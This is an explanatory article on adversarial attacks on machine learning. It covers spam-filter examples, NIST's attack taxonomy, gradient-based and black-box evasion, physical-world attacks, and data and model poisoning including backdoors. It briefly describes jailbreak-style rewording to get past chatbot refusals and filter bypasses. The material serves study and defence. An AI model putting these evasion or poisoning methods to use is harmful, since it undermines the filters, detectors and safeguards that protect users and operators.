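# Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning and the Principle of AI Security

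## What counts as an attack on a machine learning model

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail or leak information by exploiting how it learns from or responds to data. A spammer who rewords a message until a filter lets it through is using evasion, which changes the input but not the model. Someone who sends the filter's operator thousands of misleading emails, hoping the filter will learn from them, is using poisoning, which changes the model itself. Research on such attacks goes back at least to 1988, and in the 2000s the targets were mostly spam filters and detectors of computer worms. The research has since expanded to image and speech recognition, malware detection and chatbots. Governments, companies and civil society groups now include security against such attacks in their principles for AI.

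### A spam filter as the example

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using numbers that a program worked out from data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A model that sorts inputs into categories, such as a filter that labels each email "spam" or "legitimate", is called a classifier. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant, and converts the total s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The filter blocks the message if p is above one half, which happens exactly when s is above zero. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters.

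The developer collects training data, here a large stock of old emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a program adjusts the weights until the filter's outputs agree with the marks. The loss measures how far they disagree. For a spam message, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the filter assigns to spam. This loss is near zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. Once the filter does well on emails held back for testing, the developer deploys it, which means using it on real mail.

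Suppose the constant is −1 and the weights are 2 for "winner", 1.5 for "free" and −1.5 for "meeting". A message containing "winner" and "free" scores 2.5, so p is about 0.92 and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" twice, the score drops to −0.5 and p to about 0.38, so the filter lets the message through. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard reference on terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace evasion of spam filters that add up weights like this to two papers from 2004.

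Suppose the same message is in next month's training data, correctly marked as spam. The gradient entry for "meeting" is (p − 1) × 2, or about −1.2. Because this is negative, the training step raises the weight of "meeting". One such message has little effect, but with enough of them the filter starts to block invitations to real meetings. Nelson and colleagues used this effect in 2008 against a filter with a different learning rule. They wrote spam full of long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter trained on it blocked more legitimate mail.

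### Break-ins, accidents, bias and misuse

The NIST glossary defines the field by attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems". So in an adversarial attack, someone intends a failure and tries to cause it through what the model learns from or responds to.

A conventional break-in is deliberate, but it doesn't work through the model itself. A hacker who enters the mail server through a flaw in its operating system and deletes the filter has attacked a computer that happens to hold a model, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such cases to ordinary cybersecurity. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes compromising a system's resources from making its behaviour violate its objective. The spammer who added two words made the filter violate its objective without tampering with any password, file or server.

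Accidents lack the intent an attack requires, and biased datasets usually do too. If a spam filter's training data holds little legitimate mail in Portuguese, the filter may treat Portuguese words as signs of spam. The people whose mail disappears may be worse off than the victims of most attacks, but nobody targeted them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. However, a rival could produce the same bias on purpose by feeding the filter Portuguese spam, and the resulting weights might be identical. Whether a failure was an attack depends on how it came about, which inspecting the model may not reveal.

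In misuse the model does not fail at all. An employer who trains the filter to catch messages from a trade union has a filter that works. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) keeps a similar distinction, listing cyberattacks on AI systems apart from harms due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term in NIST's recent documents where earlier ones had "AI".)

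### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive models, such as spam filters, which output a label or a number, from generative models, which produce text, images or other content. Within each group, they sort attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

Attacks happen during either training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker may get hold of some of the data, labels, parameters or code, while evasion happens during deployment. Apostol Vassilev, the report's lead author, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that all models are vulnerable at every stage and that attacks are more numerous and powerful than the available defences (*NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025).

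The goals come from computer security. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service. Nelson's spam did this by making the filter block good mail, since users switch off a filter that does that. Inputs that force a model to do far more computation than usual also attack availability. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, such as "legitimate" for one particular scam. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative models, the NIST report adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

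An attacker may control the training data, the parameters, the source code or the inputs at deployment, or may have only query access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. One entry in NIST's list, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can add examples to the training data but can't choose their labels. This is realistic for malware detectors, because anyone can upload a file to a shared collection, where antivirus software labels it. With generative models, an attacker may also have resource control, which is control over the documents or web pages that a model reads while it works.

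A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. That case is more likely when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them has most of what a white-box attacker needs.

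*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, criticizes NIST's taxonomy as complex and its categories as overlapping, and sorts attacks by technical method instead. The criticism is fair, because prompt injection, which places instructions in text that a language model reads, appears in NIST's index under all four goals for generative models. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data. Their scheme shows how one attack can contribute to another, but it puts poisoning in the same class as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, although a jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters. NIST's division by stage is more useful to a defender, who has to know whether to check the training data or the incoming mail. NIST (2026) kept the same dimensions in a draft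 successor of 9 November 2026, which focuses on attacks on agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, and indexes those attacks separately.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Here are two for the spam filter. The numerical limits are invented, but the saboteur's goal and knowledge are based on Nelson's attack.

| | Spammer | Saboteur |
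|---|---|---|
| Stage | Deployment | Training |
| Goal | Integrity: a scam reaches the inbox | Availability: users give up on the filter |
| Controls | The wording of the scam | Some emails in the training data, but not their labels |
| Knows | Black box: whether a test message arrived | White box: the learning method, the word list and the training data |
| Limits | The offer and the link must stay readable; 100 test messages a day | At most 1% of the training data |
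| Succeeds if | Half of the altered messages arrive | The filter blocks one legitimate email in ten |

The rows on limits and success are the easiest to leave out, but without them a claim such as "the filter resists evasion" has no definite meaning. They also help in estimating how much a defence would slow an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If that figure applied to email, a cap of 100 test messages a day would delay the spammer by about ten days.

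Real attackers combine features from different rows. Around 2016, according to the NIST report, several groups sent Gmail millions of emails to poison its spam classifier so that other malicious emails would later get through. Like the saboteur, they attacked at the training stage, but they had the same goal as the spammer.

### Four hard cases

In a 2022 case, US federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had got fake driver's licences past the identity service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud, wearing various wigs to beat the face check. Vassilev and colleagues count this as evasion. The disguise could have fooled a human clerk too, but the definition requires neither mathematics nor a change too small for people to notice. Crude methods seem to be common. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain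 and found 100 adversarial examples, inputs that attackers had altered for evasion, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. On a strict reading, however, the wig in the ID.me case is an adversarial attack only if it turned a correct output into a wrong one. If the photo on the licence showed the same man in the same wig, the face comparison was correct and the document check was at fault.

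Using a stolen password to get into a model server is a conventional break-in, but what the intruder does next may be an attack on the model itself. If the intruder alters the parameters so that the model misbehaves, that is poisoning. Copying the parameters is ordinary file theft, though it gives the intruder white-box access for any later evasion attack.

A website owner who serves false text to scrapers, the programs that collect web pages as training data, is committing a poisoning attack if the aim is to make the finished model misbehave. The owner controls the site, so no break-in is needed, and may have a good motive, such as protecting work that others copy without asking. It still counts as an attack because the definition depends on intent and method, not justification. An owner who publishes the same falsehoods by mistake has not committed an attack, even if a model ends up repeating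 them.

Chatbot users often reword a question because their first attempt was unclear, and that is ordinary use. Rewording becomes an attack when the model has refused under a restriction and the user looks for a wording that gets around it. The model's owner intended the refusal, so an answer is a failure, and NIST's category of misuse enablement covers this. If the owner set no restriction, a user who gets help with a fraud has misused a working system rather than attacked it. Whether a given wording counts as an attack therefore depends on the restrictions the chatbot's owner has set.

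### Privacy attacks

Privacy attacks are a third family, alongside evasion and poisoning. Training data extraction makes a generative model output text or images from its training data. Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Confirming this can be damaging in itself if the data came from patients with a rare disease. One of the most efficient methods uses the model's loss. Training an email filter lowers its loss on the training emails, so an unusually low loss on an email suggests that the filter was trained on it. Model extraction uses queries to copy a model, and usually yields a near equivalent rather than the exact parameters.

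These attacks have their own methods and defences, and what follows covers evasion and poisoning. But the families interact. Wang and Luan cite evidence that poisoning can make membership inference easier, and that a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a chosen signal triggers) can make a model harder to extract. Extraction also helps with evasion. A spammer who has copied a filter can inspect the copy's weights and test any number of messages on it before sending any to the real filter.

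## Evasion: changing the input so that the model gets it wrong

The spammer who added "meeting" to a scam needed a change that pushed the filter's score below zero but left the offer readable. In every evasion attack, the attacker aims for some effect on the model's output while keeping the change to the input within a limit. This makes evasion an optimisation problem, a search for the change that does best on some measure within fixed limits.

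### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original input, written as a list of numbers, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L(θ, x, y) is the loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The attacker adds a change δ, a list as long as x, and tries to solve

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in S

where S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form to describe attacks and defences together. Usually S contains every δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

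Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attacker leaves θ unchanged and adjusts the input to raise the same loss. If there are two labels and the loss is −ln p, where p is now the probability of the correct label, the model chooses the wrong label once the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because p is then below one half.

This problem describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the δ that minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t). Some methods look for the smallest δ that produces the label the attacker wants, instead of limiting its size in advance. This gives a distance for each input, whereas a fixed budget gives an attack success rate for a set of inputs.

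### Measuring the change

Researchers mostly measure the size of δ, the change to the input, in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. The smaller of two changes under one norm can be the larger under another.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
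|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| Sixteen values move by 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

In an image, the change in the first row would look like faint grain, if it were visible at all, and the change in the second row would look like a few stray dots. Only the first change is within an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.02, and only the second is within an ℓ0 budget of 20.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its case for using the ℓ∞ norm on images on the precision of pixel values. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that. But the paper also uses a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range, on pictures of handwritten digits. A change of that size is easy to see, yet people still read the digits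 without difficulty. The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct, since otherwise the model's new answer might not be an error. Keeping the change imperceptible is one way to ensure this.

Actual attackers work under other limits. Altered malware must still run, and altered network traffic must still reach its destination. Vassilev and colleagues report that two groups applied methods from image research to such data and got inputs that could not exist. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning, while a large change can preserve it. Some chatbots refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the word was drawn with typed characters. A phishing page, a fake login page that steals passwords, only has to look plausible because the victim has no original to compare it with.

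### A linear example

A model that adds up weighted inputs shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 input values, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and correctly labels an example "positive" with a score of +0.3. As with the spam filter, a positive score means the "positive" label, here with a probability of 0.57.

The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. They lower each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raise each input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The thousand changes lower it by 0.4, to −0.1, so the probability drops to 0.475 and the label flips.

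With only 10 inputs and weights of the same size, the same attack lowers the score by 0.004, to 0.296. To flip the label, the attacker would have to move every input by more than 1.5, which is impossible if the values run from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived a general rule that if a model has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the best attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. Adding inputs makes the shift larger even though ε stays the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 input values.

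Random noise is much weaker. If each of the thousand values moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.0004 × √1000, or 0.013. That is less than a twentieth of what the attacker needs. So a classifier may cope well with random camera noise and still fail on changes of the same size that an attacker has chosen. Training on random noise hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as their attack, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

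### Gradient methods

The 2004 attacks on spam filters exploited linear models like this one. In 2013, two groups independently extended evasion to neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), attacked image-recognition networks using changes they called "hardly perceptible", and coined the term "adversarial example".

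Both groups used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, not the parameters, because a network has no single list of weights whose signs the attacker can read off. The algorithm that computes gradients in training also computes this one in a single pass.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

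The attacker runs the model on x, computes the gradient ∇ₓL, and replaces each entry with its sign, +1 or −1. The attacker then multiplies the result by ε and adds it to x, which moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The size of each entry doesn't matter because an ℓ∞ budget lets every value move the full distance regardless of the others. In the linear example, the entry for an input with weight w is (p − 1)w, or about −0.43w. Its sign is the opposite of the weight's, so the formula gives the same attack described above.

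The formula is only an approximation for a network, but it was still effective. With ε = 0.25, one of Goodfellow's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a linear model that classified digits as 3s or 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a full-sized step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made their standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

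xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attack begins at a random point within the budget. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current point xₜ and moves every value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has gone over the budget. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, a value that starts unchanged and moves the same way six times would end up 0.03 from its original value, but the projection stops it at 0.02. The attacker repeats the steps until the loss levels off, then starts again from another random point and keeps the best result.

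The attack is not guaranteed to find the worst possible δ, because a network's loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not exclude a rare, much higher peak, so a model that withstands the attack may still have an adversarial example within the budget.

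### Attacks by query and by transfer

Computing a gradient requires the parameters, so a black-box attacker has to estimate it or do without.

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one input value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses. The difference in loss divided by the distance between the two values approximates one entry of the gradient. Doing this for every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph would take about 300,000 queries. Recent attacks need fewer than 1,000 because they change many values at once or search more efficiently.

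The Boundary Attack works even when the model returns only a label. It starts from an input that the model labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and takes random steps that gradually bring it closer to the original. It rejects any step that would restore the correct label. The final input closely resembles the original but lies just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary.

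A cruder search also works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random small edits to a file and keeps the best one each time, instead of using a gradient to choose which bytes to change.

A transfer attack can work without querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting input to the target. The attacker can train the substitute on similar public data or, if some queries are possible, on the target's outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, security researchers demonstrated this method by evading Proofpoint's email protection system.

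Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network often fooled another trained on different images. Later researchers built universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and found that these also transferred between networks of different design. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that related designs share similar perturbations. Whether an attack transfers also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex a substitute model the attacker uses, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the target is robust.

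### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples work because neural networks behave almost linearly, not because deep networks (those with many layers) are extremely non-linear, as researchers had first speculated. Designers make networks behave this way because it makes them easier to train, but in a nearly linear model with many inputs, small changes add up, as in the example above. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to how well an attack based on a straight-line approximation works. Their theory also explains transfer, if different networks learn similar weights for the same task.

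*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and the study counted the pieces between an image and its adversarial example. If the theory were strictly right, both would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path in the attack's direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues had also found perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient. A weaker version of the theory could still hold, since a path can cross many pieces that all slope roughly the same way, but linearity alone doesn't explain all adversarial examples.

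Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, ears are a robust sign of a cat. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture that people never notice, may predict "cat" equally well in the training images, and nothing in standard training favors the ears.

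In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered a picture of a dog so that a standard classifier labelled it "cat", and then filed it under "cat". They did this for a whole training set, in one version choosing the new labels at random. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, but a new classifier trained on them performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It could not have learned what cats look like from visible shapes, because the pictures labelled "cat" showed other things, so the small perturbations must have carried real information about cats. This also explains transfer, because two models that learn from similar data will pick up many of the same non-robust features.

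The experiment is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only flaws in a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite some that another researcher built without using such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account and points out that the features came from supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples. A pattern that helps one supervised model imitate another may not be a property of cats that would be useful to every learner.

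If reliance on non-robust features were the main difference between machine and human vision, classifiers that avoid them should sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers already hardened against small perturbations by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). They generated 1,008 images, each tuned so that two hardened classifiers confidently gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be about 50% because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other hardened classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants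 agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so resistance to small changes evidently makes a model's vision only partly like a human's.

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. A network often stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If three features, A, B and C, are stored in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, turning on B at strength 1 changes the reading for A by −0.5, even though A itself hasn't changed. An attacker can exploit this interference by slightly activating many features that each disturb a feature that matters to the output.

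Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in small artificial models, reducing superposition made the model more robust, and making the model more robust reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, they showed only that making the model more robust reduced superposition, so superposition may cause the weakness there or just accompany it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features, and that arrangement determines which perturbations work, so networks trained on similar data have similar weaknesses. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

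The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. The dropped features did cause more interference on average than those the networks kept. Elimadi still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, and Gorton and Lewis see no consensus on it. In my reading, the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the strongest piece of evidence for a cause in the data, but none of these accounts excludes the others.

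### Attacks on physical objects

So far the attacker has set every input value exactly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only part of the scene, and the camera's distance, angle and lighting keep changing. To deal with this, researchers look for a δ that works on average over many simulated conditions:

maximise the average of L(θ, t(x + δ), y) over random transformations t

Each transformation t rotates, shrinks, darkens or otherwise distorts the altered image as a real camera might. The attacker is usually limited to a certain area, such as the surface of a sticker, but can make the pattern inside it as conspicuous as they like.

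Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or take them for someone else. Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. Such results drew wide press coverage, but most of the tests used academic models rather than the systems in cars on sale.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the commercial systems in four vehicle models, all from best-selling brands in the US. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs using published attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and vehicle, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original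 papers.

One likely reason is that once a commercial system detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until the car has passed it. This memory is separate from the classifier. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments, each independent of the others, and the attack works 90% of the time at each. The probability that the sign stays hidden is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same memory makes faking a sign easier, because a single false detection is enough. A fake that works only 10% of the time at each moment would succeed with a probability of 88%. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

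These results, presented at a security conference in February 2025, don't show that commercial cars are safe from such attacks. Two combinations worked every time, and one of them had a success rate below 20% in its original paper, so academic tests can underestimate an attack as well as overestimate it. The vehicle tests also covered only hiding attacks, the kind that the memory makes harder.

### Do real attackers work this way?

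For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no cases involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to check whether a web page imitates a known brand.

A detector of this type sorts pages by confidence. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that blocks a page if it closely resembles a brand it isn't part of, lets it through if the resemblance is low, and sends anything in between to human analysts. The 100 adversarial examples that Apruzzese and colleagues found came from this uncertain group, which, according to the study's slides, contained about 9,000 pages for July 2022, not 4,600. Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the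 training data. The 100 were among the rest, and none showed signs of optimisation beyond cropping and similar tricks.

The 100 can't be used to estimate how common evasion is, because the researchers examined only a small part of the remaining pages. The sample would also miss the most successful attacks, because a page that evades the detector completely gets a low score and never reaches the analysts. The researchers' answer on whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

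Newer evidence covers more pages but is harder to interpret. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran several detectors on 451,000 phishing sites from 2021 to 2023 and reviewed 6,000 of the failures by hand. For three of the four logo-based detectors, most of the missed pages had visible changes. The phishers had removed the logo, recoloured it, added text to it or used an outdated version. An outdated logo may not be an attempt at evasion, since the phisher could have copied an old page.

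Some of the other missed logos looked right to a person but scored below the detector's threshold. One detector required a similarity of 0.83, and 190 of the 206 lookalike logos that the researchers analysed for it scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may be tuning their images, but these scores are weak evidence of that, because every missed logo falls below the threshold by definition and a poor copy could easily land in the same range. Stronger evidence would be one phisher submitting a series of slightly different logos and keeping the one that got through.

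Phishers may have little reason to go to that trouble. Seven detectors caught between 22% and 76% of 4,190 real phishing sites, and the one that caught 76% also flagged 94% of legitimate sites. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and relied only on its knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors as impractical, because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. It also says that no real attacker is known to have used gradients against these detectors, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

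Simple evasion methods can do serious harm. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people a mix of web pages, including real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without mentioning phishing. Participants easily spotted the clumsy phishing pages, but the best ones deceived nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise. Cropping a logo is a far larger change than any researcher would call imperceptible, but the attack still works if the victim types in a password.

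This evidence weakens the claim that gradient attacks are a common threat today, but it is no reason to think that deployed models are hard to fool. Apruzzese and colleagues explain the pattern by effort, since an attacker will choose the easiest method that works. If a detector learns to handle missing logos, attackers have reason to try the next easiest method. Gradient attacks take less effort when the attacker has the parameters of a public model or a good substitute. The effort required also depends on the system around the model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Spammers see the system's response only after a delay, so they may not learn which change made the difference.

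## Poisoning: changing what a model learns from

A poisoning attack alters a model's training data, or the finished model before deployment, so that the model misbehaves in use. One successful attack on a spam filter can affect everything the filter handles afterwards, whereas a spammer who evades the filter has to disguise every message.

### What the attacker gets

Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general. In 2006, Perdisci and colleagues studied systems that gathered suspicious network traffic, found the byte strings shared by copies of a computer worm, and used those strings as a signature to block the worm. They showed that a worm could make these systems produce useless signatures by sending decoy traffic along with each real copy. Nelson's 2008 attack on a spam filter also degraded the whole filter.

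Targeted poisoning leaves the model accurate on nearly everything but causes errors on inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as a particular scam or one person's face. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger that the attacker can later add to any input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

### How the attacker tampers

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. The spam filter gave the message containing "winner" and "free" a 0.92 probability of being spam. With the correct label, the gradient entry for "winner" is 0.92 − 1, or −0.08, and training barely raises the weight because the prediction is already close to the label. If the attacker flips the label to "legitimate", the entry is 0.92, and training lowers the weight by about twelve times as much. Examples that a model gets badly wrong change it the most, so at first one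 flipped label can cancel about twelve correct ones.

Attackers who can't choose the labels need clean-label poisoning, in which every example has the right label. Nelson's attack already worked this way, since the spam in it was marked as spam. An attacker might also want an image classifier to label one particular photo of a dog "cat". They take a photo of a cat and change it slightly, so that people still label it "cat" but the network's internal values for it are close to those for the dog photo. Training on the altered photo teaches the network to associate similar values with "cat", so it labels the dog photo "cat" too. Someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning under attacks on both availability and integrity, because it can be used for either.

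Model poisoning changes a model's parameters directly, rather than through its training data. An attacker can do this in federated learning, where many devices each train a copy of a model and a server averages their updates. An attacker who controls one device out of 100 can multiply its update by 100 to cancel out the averaging, unless the server limits the size of updates. Attackers can also tamper with a finished model and pass it on to people who will build on it.

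### An optimisation problem with two levels

In evasion the parameters θ stay fixed, but a poisoner has to search for data whose effect on θ depends on how the developer trains. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In the notation used here:

maximise A(θ\*) over every P in C

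where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P)

D is the developer's clean data, P is the poisoned data, and C contains every P that the threat model allows, such as sets that make up at most 1% of the total. The attacker chooses P, and the developer then minimises the loss L on D and P together. A is the attack's score, which depends only on the trained model.

For availability poisoning, A is the model's average loss on ordinary inputs. For targeted poisoning, A is how often the model gives the chosen inputs the label the attacker wants. A backdoor attacker wants the model to give that label to inputs with the trigger and to have low loss on all other inputs, so that nobody becomes suspicious.

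This is much harder to solve than the evasion problem, because testing a single candidate for P means training a model. Calculus can sometimes predict how θ\* would move if one poisoned example changed slightly, but a standard method inverts a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries. In practice, attackers often compute P for a simpler substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target, or settle for data that works but isn't optimal. A basic backdoor needs no optimisation. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and labels them with the desired output.

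### A detector that takes an average

For a very simple model, the attacker can solve the problem by hand. Suppose a detector has learned from 100 normal readings, all 0, and flags any reading more than 2 away from their average. The attacker wants a reading of 3 to pass, so the average has to reach 1. Training here means taking the average, which is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the readings.

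If every new reading enters the training data, the attacker can send readings of 10. Eleven bring the average to 110/111, just short of 1, and a twelfth brings it to 1.07. A single reading of 101 would also be enough.

Now suppose the developer accepts only readings up to 2, the highest the original detector allows. The attacker then needs 100 readings of 2 to bring the average to 200/200, or 1.

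Finally, suppose the developer updates the average after each reading and admits anything within 2 of the new average. The first poisoned reading, at 2, moves the average to about 0.02, so the next one can be 2.02. The nth poisoned reading raises the average by 2/(100 + n). After 66 poisoned readings, the average is 1.01. The 66th is almost 3, which the original detector would have flagged.

| Readings admitted to the training data | Poisoned readings needed | Share of new readings needed |
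|---|---|---|
| All, with the attacker sending 10s | 12 | Over 10% |
| Those up to 2 | 100 | Over 50% |
| Those within 2 of the current average | 66 | Over 33% |

The last column is for a detector that keeps receiving normal readings of 0 during the attack. If 5% of new readings are poisoned and all are 10s, the average settles at about 0.5 and never reaches 1.

Filtering means the attacker needs about eight times as many readings, and continual retraining undoes a third of that. Retraining also lets the attacker push the average further. The average can never reach 2 under the fixed limit, however many readings the attacker sends, but under the moving limit 350 readings take it to 3, and it can keep rising. If the detector keeps only its latest 100 readings, each poisoned reading also pushes out a normal one, and only 41 are enough. A developer who retrains continually should therefore compare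 new data with a fixed, trusted set as well as with the current model, which the attacker may already have shifted.

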